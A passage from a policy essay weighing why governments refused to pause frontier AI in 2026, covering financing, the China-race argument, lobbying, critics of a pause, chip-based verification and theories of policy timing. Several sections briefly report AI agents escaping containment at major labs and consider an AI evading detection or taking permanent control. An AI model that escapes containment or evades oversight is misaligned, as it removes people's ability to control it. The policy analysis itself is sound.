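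Debt could make the damage worse. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund, describes circular financing, in which AI companies fund one another. For example, a chipmaker might invest in a laboratory that promises to buy its chips. The paper reviews 14 such deals since 2023, in which about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt were exchanged for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a pause stopped one laboratory from growing enough to keep its promises, its suppliers would lose revenue and their lenders would be less likely to be repaid. Vamvakidis and Wu also think governments are much less able than they used to be to support an economy after a shock. Their warning concerns a fall in AI investment for any reason, so a government that refuses a pause could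 still face a crash, but nobody could blame it for starting one.

A pause would free some of the money and labour for other uses. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that house-building fell by 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres squeezed it out, and Baker reports that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers. A pause could bring cheaper homes and perhaps lower interest rates, so its net cost would be smaller than the gross figures. But people who might buy a house in two years do not lobby for a pause on AI, whereas a president can use good growth figures immediately. On the day the first growth estimate came out, five days before the midterm elections, President Trump cited it to reporters on the way to a rally.

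### How the race with China became the standard argument

Most of the people who first argued in Washington that America was racing China in AI had goals other than stopping a pause. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that China would overtake the United States by 2025. In 2018 Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

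The big internet companies used China as an argument against privacy and competition law. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, a photographer captured notes that read "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In September 2021, twelve former security officials warned that competition bills would help China, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of those companies, documents both episodes. It also points out that China was tightening competition enforcement against its own leading companies, Alibaba and Tencent, at about the same time.

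The argument that slowing AI would help foreign competitors predates proposals for a pause. In April 2023, within weeks of the open letter, Senator Mike Rounds and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, said that a pause would strengthen competitors such as China. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* includes their statements in a timeline of similar ones since 2017.

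Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest account of who spread the argument and what they stood to gain. Defence contractors used the argument to sell to the Pentagon. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional committee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI, and in 2022 the company won a $249 million defence contract. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed California's SB 1047 and said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 policy requests to the Trump administration, which ranged from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules, mentioned China more than 30 times. The administration began its AI plan that July by declaring that America was in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI.

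People who feared advanced AI also helped spread the argument. Officials under President Biden, some of them from research institutes that study catastrophic risk, came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) would gain a lasting military advantage. Amodei argued in a 2024 essay that democracies should build powerful AI quickly and deny rivals the chips to do so. The argument therefore cannot be only an excuse for seeking profit. Some of the people asking for a slower pace in 2026 had told the US government for years that it must not lose the AI race.

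Transformer concludes that the industry has overstated the race with China. China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading AI through the economy and mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for research on catastrophic AI risk, which may bias it towards this conclusion, but the Chinese documents are public. However, they do not show whether Chinese companies would keep training stronger models if American companies stopped, which is the question that matters for a pause. Companies can do that without a national plan, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build general intelligence.

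Talk of a race may also make a joint pause harder to reach. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said the opening line of the American plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. If those people lose influence, China is less likely to pause, which strengthens the American case against pausing alone.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies are spending far more on federal lobbying than they did two years ago. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted about $7.5 million in lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three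 months (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). These disclosures seldom show what a company asked for, and high spending does not necessarily mean opposition to regulation. Anthropic, which wants stricter rules, spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026).

Most of the AI industry's campaign money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Before the 2026 midterms, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost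 in South Carolina* (2026).

That spending came from two opposed networks. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is also among its largest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

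Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. After that the industry became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

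The spending record supports the theory less clearly than the totals suggest. In the most expensive race, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as its opponents, although an advocate for AI safety told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Public First, which backed that side, was not asking for a pause, and people who want one have no comparable sponsor.

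Election results may also be a poor measure of the influence this spending buys. Leading the Future copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which builds up a large fund and uses it to punish a few opponents as a warning to the rest. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the crypto industry's influence in Congress comes from legislators' fear of its political committees, and that its losses in November have weakened that fear. The same may now be true of the AI industry. Still, the largest data-centre operators planned to invest about 8,000 times as much in 2026 as the AI super PACs spent on Congress, so the industry could afford to try again with far more money.

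### Governments that imposed the cost anyway

Governments do sometimes make a few powerful companies pay for a public benefit. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90% within about six years, although the companies said they did not know how. Governments later agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out profitable chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In the spring of 2020 many governments closed much of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of Covid, at a cost far above 1% of GDP. The race with China has also led the US government to impose costs on a few companies. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia has since called such export controls "misguided".

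Someone who thinks incentives decide can explain each of these cases. Covid deaths came within weeks, so politicians could not leave them to a successor. Carmakers could pass the cost on and keep selling cars. The chip controls offered a way to hold a rival back, and officials under Trump have moved closer to Nvidia's position. But if supporters of this view can find a fitting incentive after every decision, no decision could prove them wrong. The view is useful only if they can specify beforehand what would make a government accept the cost of a pause.

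This view also has to explain why, in September 2026, the White House offered only a voluntary accord when the heads of the four biggest laboratories asked for a slower pace. If organised companies decided the matter, their request should have carried great weight. One explanation is that the industry is divided, and that the investors behind Leading the Future still want light regulation. Another is that a president has reasons to protect growth and stay ahead of China whatever the companies say. The second explanation fits the official statements better, and it implies that lobbying matters less than many campaigners believe.

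Countries with few or no frontier developers are another difficulty for the theory, because they would lose little by banning frontier training but have not done so. By the break-even calculation, this may be because a ban in a country where nobody trains frontier models removes almost no risk, so even a very small cost would outweigh the benefit. Such a country could press for an international halt instead, and the theory is less able to explain why so few have tried.

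Wilson's table also predicts that halts are easier to win where the harm falls on a small number of people who live close together. Neighbours of a planned data centre know what they could lose, and in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

If incentives decide, a verified halt in China or a collapse in AI shares should make governments more willing to pause, even if campaigners' message stays the same. An accident should matter only as far as it changes what officials expect to lose. This explanation would be hard to defend if a government ordered a halt while AI investment was booming, China was still training models and the companies were still opposed.

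## The view that governments were right to refuse

A government can have selfish reasons for refusing a pause and still be right to refuse. Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution defended refusal in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, within about a week of the 2023 open letter. All three had just served on an AI commission set up by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later offered a broader theory in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and think that if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse.

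These critics object to stopping development, but few oppose all regulation. The Chamber asked for "risk-based" rules two weeks before the letter, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Calls for AI Regulation* (2023).

### Probabilities without a record

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Daniel Castro of ITIF replied in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) that no historical record or empirical model can produce such a number. To cause human extinction, AI would have to become far more capable, acquire aims that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and overcome every remaining obstacle. Castro compares the fear to the worry that the Large Hadron Collider,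 a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the planet.

Even a long chain of conditions can leave a worrying probability. If each of Castro's five steps has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is about 8%, and if each has a 20% chance, it is about 0.03%. Nobody can show which figure is closer to the truth, so the uncertainty counts against confident low estimates as much as against Hubinger's. The collider comparison also favours Castro less than it seems, because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm, and AI researchers have no equivalent evidence of safety.

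Events in 2026 weakened this argument. That spring, Koopman and Frazier (2026) of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, wrote that "the catastrophic predictions failed to materialize". By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents (LawAI 2026). Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, answers that testers at Anthropic and Meta had given their models internet access by mistake, and that the remedy is better testing. That is a fair point about the models' motives, but human failure to contain AI is one of the steps in Castro's chain. The incidents provide much less evidence about whether AI would develop lasting aims of its own.

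Sceptics can still cite forecasts. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a survey from last spring in which about 80% of each group polled (economists, AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public) expected the world of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. However, the survey was taken before the July attack, and about a fifth of each group did not share that expectation.

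### What delay would cost

Orrell, Thierer and Meserole warned that a pause could delay or prevent medical advances like those they had heard doctors at the Cleveland Clinic describe, such as AI that detects strokes and cancers early. The Chamber's report projected that AI would add $13 trillion to global growth by 2030. Londoño added a 2026 case in which Stanford researchers used AI to help make new viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria. Senator Sanders had cited the same work as a reason to pause.

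Pause advocates reply that most of these benefits don't depend on the next frontier model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping current applications available. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory supports this reply. If hospitals and firms need years to reorganise around a new capability, a six-month halt at the frontier would deprive them of little in the near term. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, Pethokoukis (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve paper found AI has so far played little or no part in the recent rise in American productivity growth, although he expects that to change.

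Some benefits would still arrive late, and people would die waiting for them. If advanced AI will eventually save a million lives a year, and a one-year pause delays all of that benefit, the pause would lead to a million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save as many lives on average if it cut the risk of extinction by one eightieth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks a pause would reduce the risk by even slightly more than that should accept the delay, so the argument from lost benefits works mainly for people who already think the risk is tiny or that a pause would not reduce it.

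### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, regulators must stop an activity that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. Sunstein pointed out that stopping can cause serious harm too. A regulator who holds back a drug because of possible side effects leaves patients untreated, and one who closes nuclear plants may increase pollution from coal. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both the activity and stopping it. People think the principle is a clear guide only because they notice one danger and overlook the other.

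AEI's *Do We Need a Reboot?* applies similar reasoning to AI, suggesting that the technology could solve problems that threaten human existence. It argues that caution is often not "free", even though it looks that way. *Radical Optionality* adds that a principle built on uncertainty about the risks gives legislators little basis for deciding which activities to restrict.

Sunstein still defended a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities and one option has a far worse worst case than the others, he held that regulators may reasonably avoid that option if doing so is not too costly and does not create a comparable danger. Pause advocates can use this rule, and Castro's claim that nobody can put a number on the risk of extinction helps them meet its first condition. But a pause may not meet the last condition, because stopping AI also has a catastrophic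 worst case if AI would have prevented a devastating pandemic. A one-year pause would prolong the exposure to that risk by about a year, while a permanent ban would prolong it indefinitely. Sunstein's objection is therefore much stronger against the ban in the Sanders and Casar bill than against a short pause.

### Whether inspectors could verify a halt

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical bottleneck that inspectors could use to enforce limits on AI. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In AI, the main techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would need to license models, restrict downloads and perhaps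 control what researchers publish. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that even the nuclear precedent is encouraging, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Advocates of a pause answer that chips are the bottleneck. Governments could require manufacturers to record who buys advanced chips, send inspectors to large data centres and check how operators use them. President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs. If each chip completed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what laboratories were getting from their best chips that year, a company with 25,000 chips would finish a run of that size in about four months, while a group hiding 1,000 chips in a warehouse would need almost eight years.

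That advantage shrinks as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, after three years the warehouse could produce an equally capable model in under four months. Monitoring chips could therefore support a pause of a year or two, but a ban lasting decades would also need ever lower limits on computing power or restrictions on research. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that controls would tend to grow, but they mainly discuss keeping existing capabilities from criminals, which is harder than stopping anyone from training a stronger model.

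Their alternative is resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments would pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and would screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work no matter who built the attacker's tools. They offer less protection against an AI system that can attack better than humans can defend, which is the case pause advocates fear most. Resilience is also compatible with a pause. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

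### Pausing alone and pausing together

Orrell, Thierer and Meserole argued that a halt by one side would erode the advantage of democracies over China. They recalled that the Soviet Union rapidly developed biological weapons despite a treaty against them. Londoño similarly argues that if those defending against crime stop improving their models, attackers will have time to catch up.

This objection is strong against a pause by one country but much weaker against a conditional one. A government could promise to stop on the day its main rivals stop and inspectors confirm it, and if the rivals refused, it would have given up nothing. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) accepts slowing down if Washington secures matching restraint from Beijing, although an AEI fellow helped write the 2023 case against a pause. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the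 Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that Anthropic has argued for mechanisms, agreed in advance, that would slow or halt development when models cross set levels of capability. Such conditions bring the argument back to verification, because a promise to match a rival's halt works only if cheating can be detected.

The incidents of 2026 also weakened the objection's assumption that the leading developers are more careful than those behind them. Three of the four organisations that announced containment failures that summer were leading American companies. Chinese laboratories may well be less careful, but failures in America can't establish that.

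### Chips that accumulate during a halt

Factories could keep making chips during a halt to training. Suppose a company normally doubles the computing power behind its largest model every six months and tests each new version. After a one-year pause, it could own enough chips to quadruple that computing power at once. Its new model might be no stronger than it would have been without the pause, but researchers would have missed the intermediate version, where they might have noticed a dangerous tendency while it was still manageable.

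Regulators could limit how quickly companies scale up after a pause. They could, for example, forbid any training run more than twice the size of the largest model that had passed its tests. The pause could also cover chip purchases, and companies might buy fewer chips anyway if they could not train with them. These answers are reasonable, but the 2023 letter contained none of them. Hundreds of billions of dollars now go into data centres each year, so a badly designed pause would leave more capacity unused than it would have in 2023.

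Koopman and Frazier have a related worry: "You cannot design institutions for technology you've frozen". Castro likewise expects stronger models to help researchers find flaws and test safeguards. But researchers could still study existing models during a pause, and after the summer of 2026 they have plenty to study. They might learn more from stronger models, but developers would first have to build the systems whose control is in doubt.

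### Rules that protect the leaders

Critics also suspect that safety rules would shelter the companies that already dominate AI. *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, gives the usual explanation, which is that large firms can spread the cost of compliance over more customers, while small firms leave the market or never start. Mittal's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* argues that Senator Sanders's proposed pause would reward the biggest technology companies and harm American AI, to China's benefit.

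Critics can point to the companies' conduct. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan to write several state AI laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Karpf, who supports regulation, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. In November an outside group found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

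Wilson (2024) replies in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that safety tests cost little compared with training a frontier model, so the price of training keeps newcomers out. That answers the complaint about testing, but a pause would affect competition differently. A halt above a fixed level of computing power would restrict the leaders first, while smaller firms could keep training until they reached the same level. If followers are only months behind, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, a year's halt would wipe out much of the leaders' advantage. Critics who say that a pause would protect American incumbents and also let China catch up need to explain why domestic rivals would not catch up too. The charge of protecting incumbents is strongest against permanent licensing, because the leaders can help write the conditions.

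Bradley, writing for the Chamber, a business lobby, defends a time-limited halt to state AI rules because it would give Congress "breathing room" to write a good federal law. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a pause in AI development for a similar reason, to allow time to write good rules.

### Telling judgement from interest or neglect

An official's motive for making an argument affects what would change their mind, but not whether the argument is true. One way to infer the motive is to check whether the government does the other things its stated reason requires.

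| Stated reason for refusing | What a government that meant it would also do |
|---|---|
| The risk is too uncertain | Pay for research to reduce the uncertainty and say which findings would change its decision |
| Nobody could verify a pause | Fund chip tracking and trial inspections |
| A rival would take the lead | Offer to stop if the rival stops |
| Resilience works better | Pay for defences in hospitals, power grids and laboratories |
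| Rules protect incumbents | Design rules that spare small firms, and enforce competition law |

The American refusal looks poor by the resilience test. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame the government's difficulty in passing and carrying out ordinary policy, so the failure may show weakness more than bad faith. Either way, Washington's reason for refusing a pause was not that it had chosen resilience instead.

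Other evidence suggests that officials were exercising judgement. The Free Beacon reports that President Trump moved away from a hands-off approach during the summer and began limiting the release of frontier models because they could threaten computer security. An official who had paid no attention, or who cared only about the companies' revenue, would have had little reason to make that change. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Thierer's rule as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. The July attack arguably met that condition for cybersecurity, so someone applying the rule consistently would now have to argue that narrower laws can deal with the threat. Trump did not make that argument when he dismissed the critics in September.

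## The view that timing decides

Legislatures sometimes pass a law they rejected a few years earlier, after hearing much the same arguments both times. Several political scientists explain such reversals by the timing of the proposal. If they are right, a pause that failed in 2023 could pass in 2027 with the same message and the same opponents. Advocates would then have to work out when to propose it and whether proposing it too early does harm.

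### Early control and late knowledge

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, and this seldom happens. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people and institutions have by then adapted to the technology, and those who want to keep it obstruct control. American sales of leaded petrol, for example, stopped for about a year in 1925, two years after the product was introduced, but regulators who began removing it in the 1970s needed more than two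 decades.

Amodei's complaint that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from illustrates the early half of this dilemma. Spending illustrates the late half. The largest data-centre operators expected to invest more than four times as much in 2026 as in 2023, so a halt now would threaten far more jobs, loans and share prices than a halt in 2023 would have. Some things have become easier, though, because several governments now have institutes that test frontier models, and almost none did when the letter came out.

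Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. A six-month pause seems to qualify, but a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it for anyone to download. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that regulation is so easy to undo. In a 2024 essay excerpted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark argued that governments rarely give back powers, so the powers they receive today are the minimum they will hold in future. This objection applies more strongly to permanent licensing than to a pause with an end date, although Clark included a temporary worldwide shutdown among the ideas that worried him.

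The dilemma also assumes that people who wait can still act later, though with more difficulty. That would not be true if an AI system took permanent control. This possibility strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is complete, but it does not help an official decide which unproven dangers to take seriously.

### Windows, accidents and boredom

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why some ideas suddenly become law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three mostly separate "streams": problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists have worked on, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and who holds office. When the streams meet, they open a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting. *Multiple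 streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) argues that even when officials' attention shifts dramatically to a problem, policy may change as dramatically only if they are willing and able to solve it.

Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists several ways a policy window can close: the crisis passes, a key person leaves, the problem seems to have been fixed, or no single alternative emerges. The last is a risk for AI campaigners, because people alarmed by the same incident have asked for a ban on superintelligence, a halt to data centres, outside audits, and a 60- to 90-day wait between models. A voluntary accord could also close the window by making the problem look solved.

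The weakness of Kingdon's account is that researchers usually recognise a policy window after a law has passed. The account also doesn't easily explain why some subjects stay on the agenda for years without policy changing. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a rival idea from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who argued that a "policy monopoly" can control both how people define an issue and who gets a hearing. If the White House treats AI mainly as a race with China, an accident may attract much attention without changing who gets a hearing.

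Accidents matter in all these accounts, and Thomas Birkland has studied them most closely. A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that draws public and official attention to a danger. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) finds that most such events, among the natural disasters and industrial accidents it covers, changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also bring new groups into politics, and groups often tried to expand or contain the issue. The results varied widely. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill along the Alaskan coast in 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 achieved less, because its effects were hard to see and the two sides were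 already entrenched.

An AI incident could easily resemble Three Mile Island. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody in July 2026, and few people can picture an intrusion into a computer system. People can also disagree about what such an event means. Birkland (2019) questioned his own earlier assumption that an accident at a definite place and time leaves less room for argument about its cause. Londoño and Amodei have drawn opposite lessons from the containment failures of 2026.

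Public attention fades quickly even after a vivid event. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs divided public interest in a problem into five stages, which Simonpoli (2023) summarises. At first only specialists or victims care. Then an event alarms everyone, and people are confident that they can fix the problem quickly. Next they learn what they would have to give up to fix it. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, others feel threatened and the rest get bored. In the last stage, attention returns only now and then. Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and stop being exciting. Extinction risk threatens everyone rather than a minority, but it has not hurt anyone yet, so people's own lives do not remind them of it.

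Downs based the cycle on his impressions of environmental politics. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, which came during the height of public concern or just after it. Where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. Some of that increase may reflect the general growth of government, and a reorganisation can leave policy unchanged. Still, the increase suggests that a burst of attention leaves behind officials whose job is to keep working on the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ministers set up at the height of the alarm about AI in 2023, is an example.

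| Theory | Pause proposed early | Proposed during an alarm | Proposed late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collingridge | Cheap to impose, but nobody can show it is needed | Better evidence, higher cost | The need is clear, but too many people depend on the technology |
| Kingdon | Fails, but becomes familiar | Can pass if the text is ready and leaders are willing | Waits for another window |
| Birkland | Gets little attention | Gains most if the damage is visible and the sides are not yet entrenched | Depends on the groups that the event brought into politics |
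| Downs | Interests few people | Popular until people learn the cost | Gets less attention than at the peak, but more than before it |

### Why voters seldom reward prevention

A politician who acts early also needs a reason to expect credit for it. Natural disasters offer a way to check whether voters give that credit, since governments spend money both before and after them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and disaster damage for 3,141 United States counties, leaving out Alaska, which does not report votes by county. The spending included relief, mostly payments to victims such as farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning.

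They used regression analysis to compare each county with itself over time, controlling for the damage it had suffered, its previous vote and anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county when relief over the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 a head, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly below zero, and its margin of error rules out a reward larger than about a seventh of that for the same percentage increase in relief.

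The preparedness spending that voters ignored saved more than it cost. A 1% rise in this spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage in the later cycles averaged $47 billion, so the saving was about $49.4 million, while 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage within one cycle. Flood walls keep working after that, though they wear out, and the total comes to about $15 with 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation. This is an average, so an additional project would probably save less. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government nevertheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

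Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Voters rewarded relief from three years earlier about as much as relief in an election year, so short memories alone do not explain the result. They ignored preparedness projects both large and small, including those a president had started and finished within one term. They rewarded relief paid to individuals, but not relief that went to whole communities, such as clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would have rewarded it if it had.

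A pause is an even harder case. Its benefit would go to everyone at once, and if it worked, no catastrophe would occur to show that it had been needed. Programmers spent years correcting computers that could not handle the year 2000, and when the date passed quietly, many people decided that the danger had been invented. *Import AI 410* (Clark, 2025) describes the resulting predicament, in which an official who averts an AI catastrophe has prevented something most people had never heard of and most of the rest did not expect. Voters barely notice a flood wall, but they would notice a pause if their savings fell. Economists could also work out the value of flood walls from 20 years of floods, whereas a successful worldwide pause would leave no world without a pause to compare with.

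The study also contains exceptions that favour the timing view. Experts warned in January 2005 that levees in California's Central Valley were a "ticking time bomb". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, including 67% in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little. A disaster elsewhere had made prevention popular, and it helped that Californian experts had already identified the work. Interest faded in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents named levees and flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2% of voters named them as the top concern. The questions differed, but probably not enough to explain so large a fall. After an earlier hurricane, in 1965, engineers had planned to finish the city's new defences by 1978, but the work was still unfinished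 when Katrina hit.

Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a more hopeful study, which found that people opposed the spending because they lacked information about the advantages of preparing, not because they lacked experience with disasters. If so, advocates could win support by explaining the benefit. But levee advocates can cite $15 saved per dollar spent, and nobody has a comparable figure for a pause.

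### Whether to ask early

Some people who feared extinction from AI were uneasy about the publicity the subject received in 2023. They imagined that truly dangerous AI was still 20 years away. By about 2028, the public would have seen useful products and ordinary harms but no catastrophe. Politicians who had backed the warnings would look foolish, and would be hardest to persuade just as the danger became real. Others replied that AI would keep improving visibly, so nobody would regard the matter as closed, and the events of 2026 favour their view.

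Another reason for restraint, in Clark's 2024 essay, is that drastic proposals create opposition. People who believe they are saving the human race tend not to notice how unreasonable they sound to everyone else, and they provoke those who stand to lose into organising. Clark preferred to ask early for measures that would be useful in any future, above all government monitoring of what AI systems can do. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, picks out the essay's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about a price and still go bankrupt before the market reaches it.

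Kingdon's work supports the opposite advice, that advocates need to do what he called "softening up" before a window opens, which *Policy Windows* describes as preparing the political climate for a proposal. Officials who first hear of computing thresholds in the week after an accident are unlikely to write good ones. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, Congress had years of old bills to work from and still took 17 months to pass a law. When scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, governments had just signed a framework treaty on the ozone layer. However, accounts of policy windows tend to feature proposals that eventually succeeded and include little about the many that specialists prepared for windows that never opened.

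Waiting for a clear warning is dangerous because one may never come. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares call one version of this problem *The Lemoine Effect*, after a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious. Early warning signs appear in weak systems that threaten nobody, researchers get used to them, and the same behaviour in a stronger system no longer shocks anyone. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that progress has become hard to see, much as a spectator beside a track struggles to tell a car doing 400 miles an hour from one doing 150.

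Much of this dispute is about publicity more than preparation. If the danger arrives late, an advocate loses little credibility for having drafted a bill, tested ways to count chips and briefed a few legislators, but a good deal more for having told the public that disaster was two years away.

### What a failed alarm costs

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, thinks advocates worry too much about false alarms. In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, she argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, it is worth answering up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. Even when a warning of a 10% danger is accurate, no disaster should follow nine times out of ten. Suppose an official is 50% confident that each of a group's warnings marks a 10% chance of disaster, and otherwise thinks that none of them marks any danger. After one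 warning without a disaster, that confidence should fall to 47%. After five it should be 37%, and after twenty about 11%. A few warnings without a disaster are therefore weak evidence against the group, but a long series of them is strong evidence.

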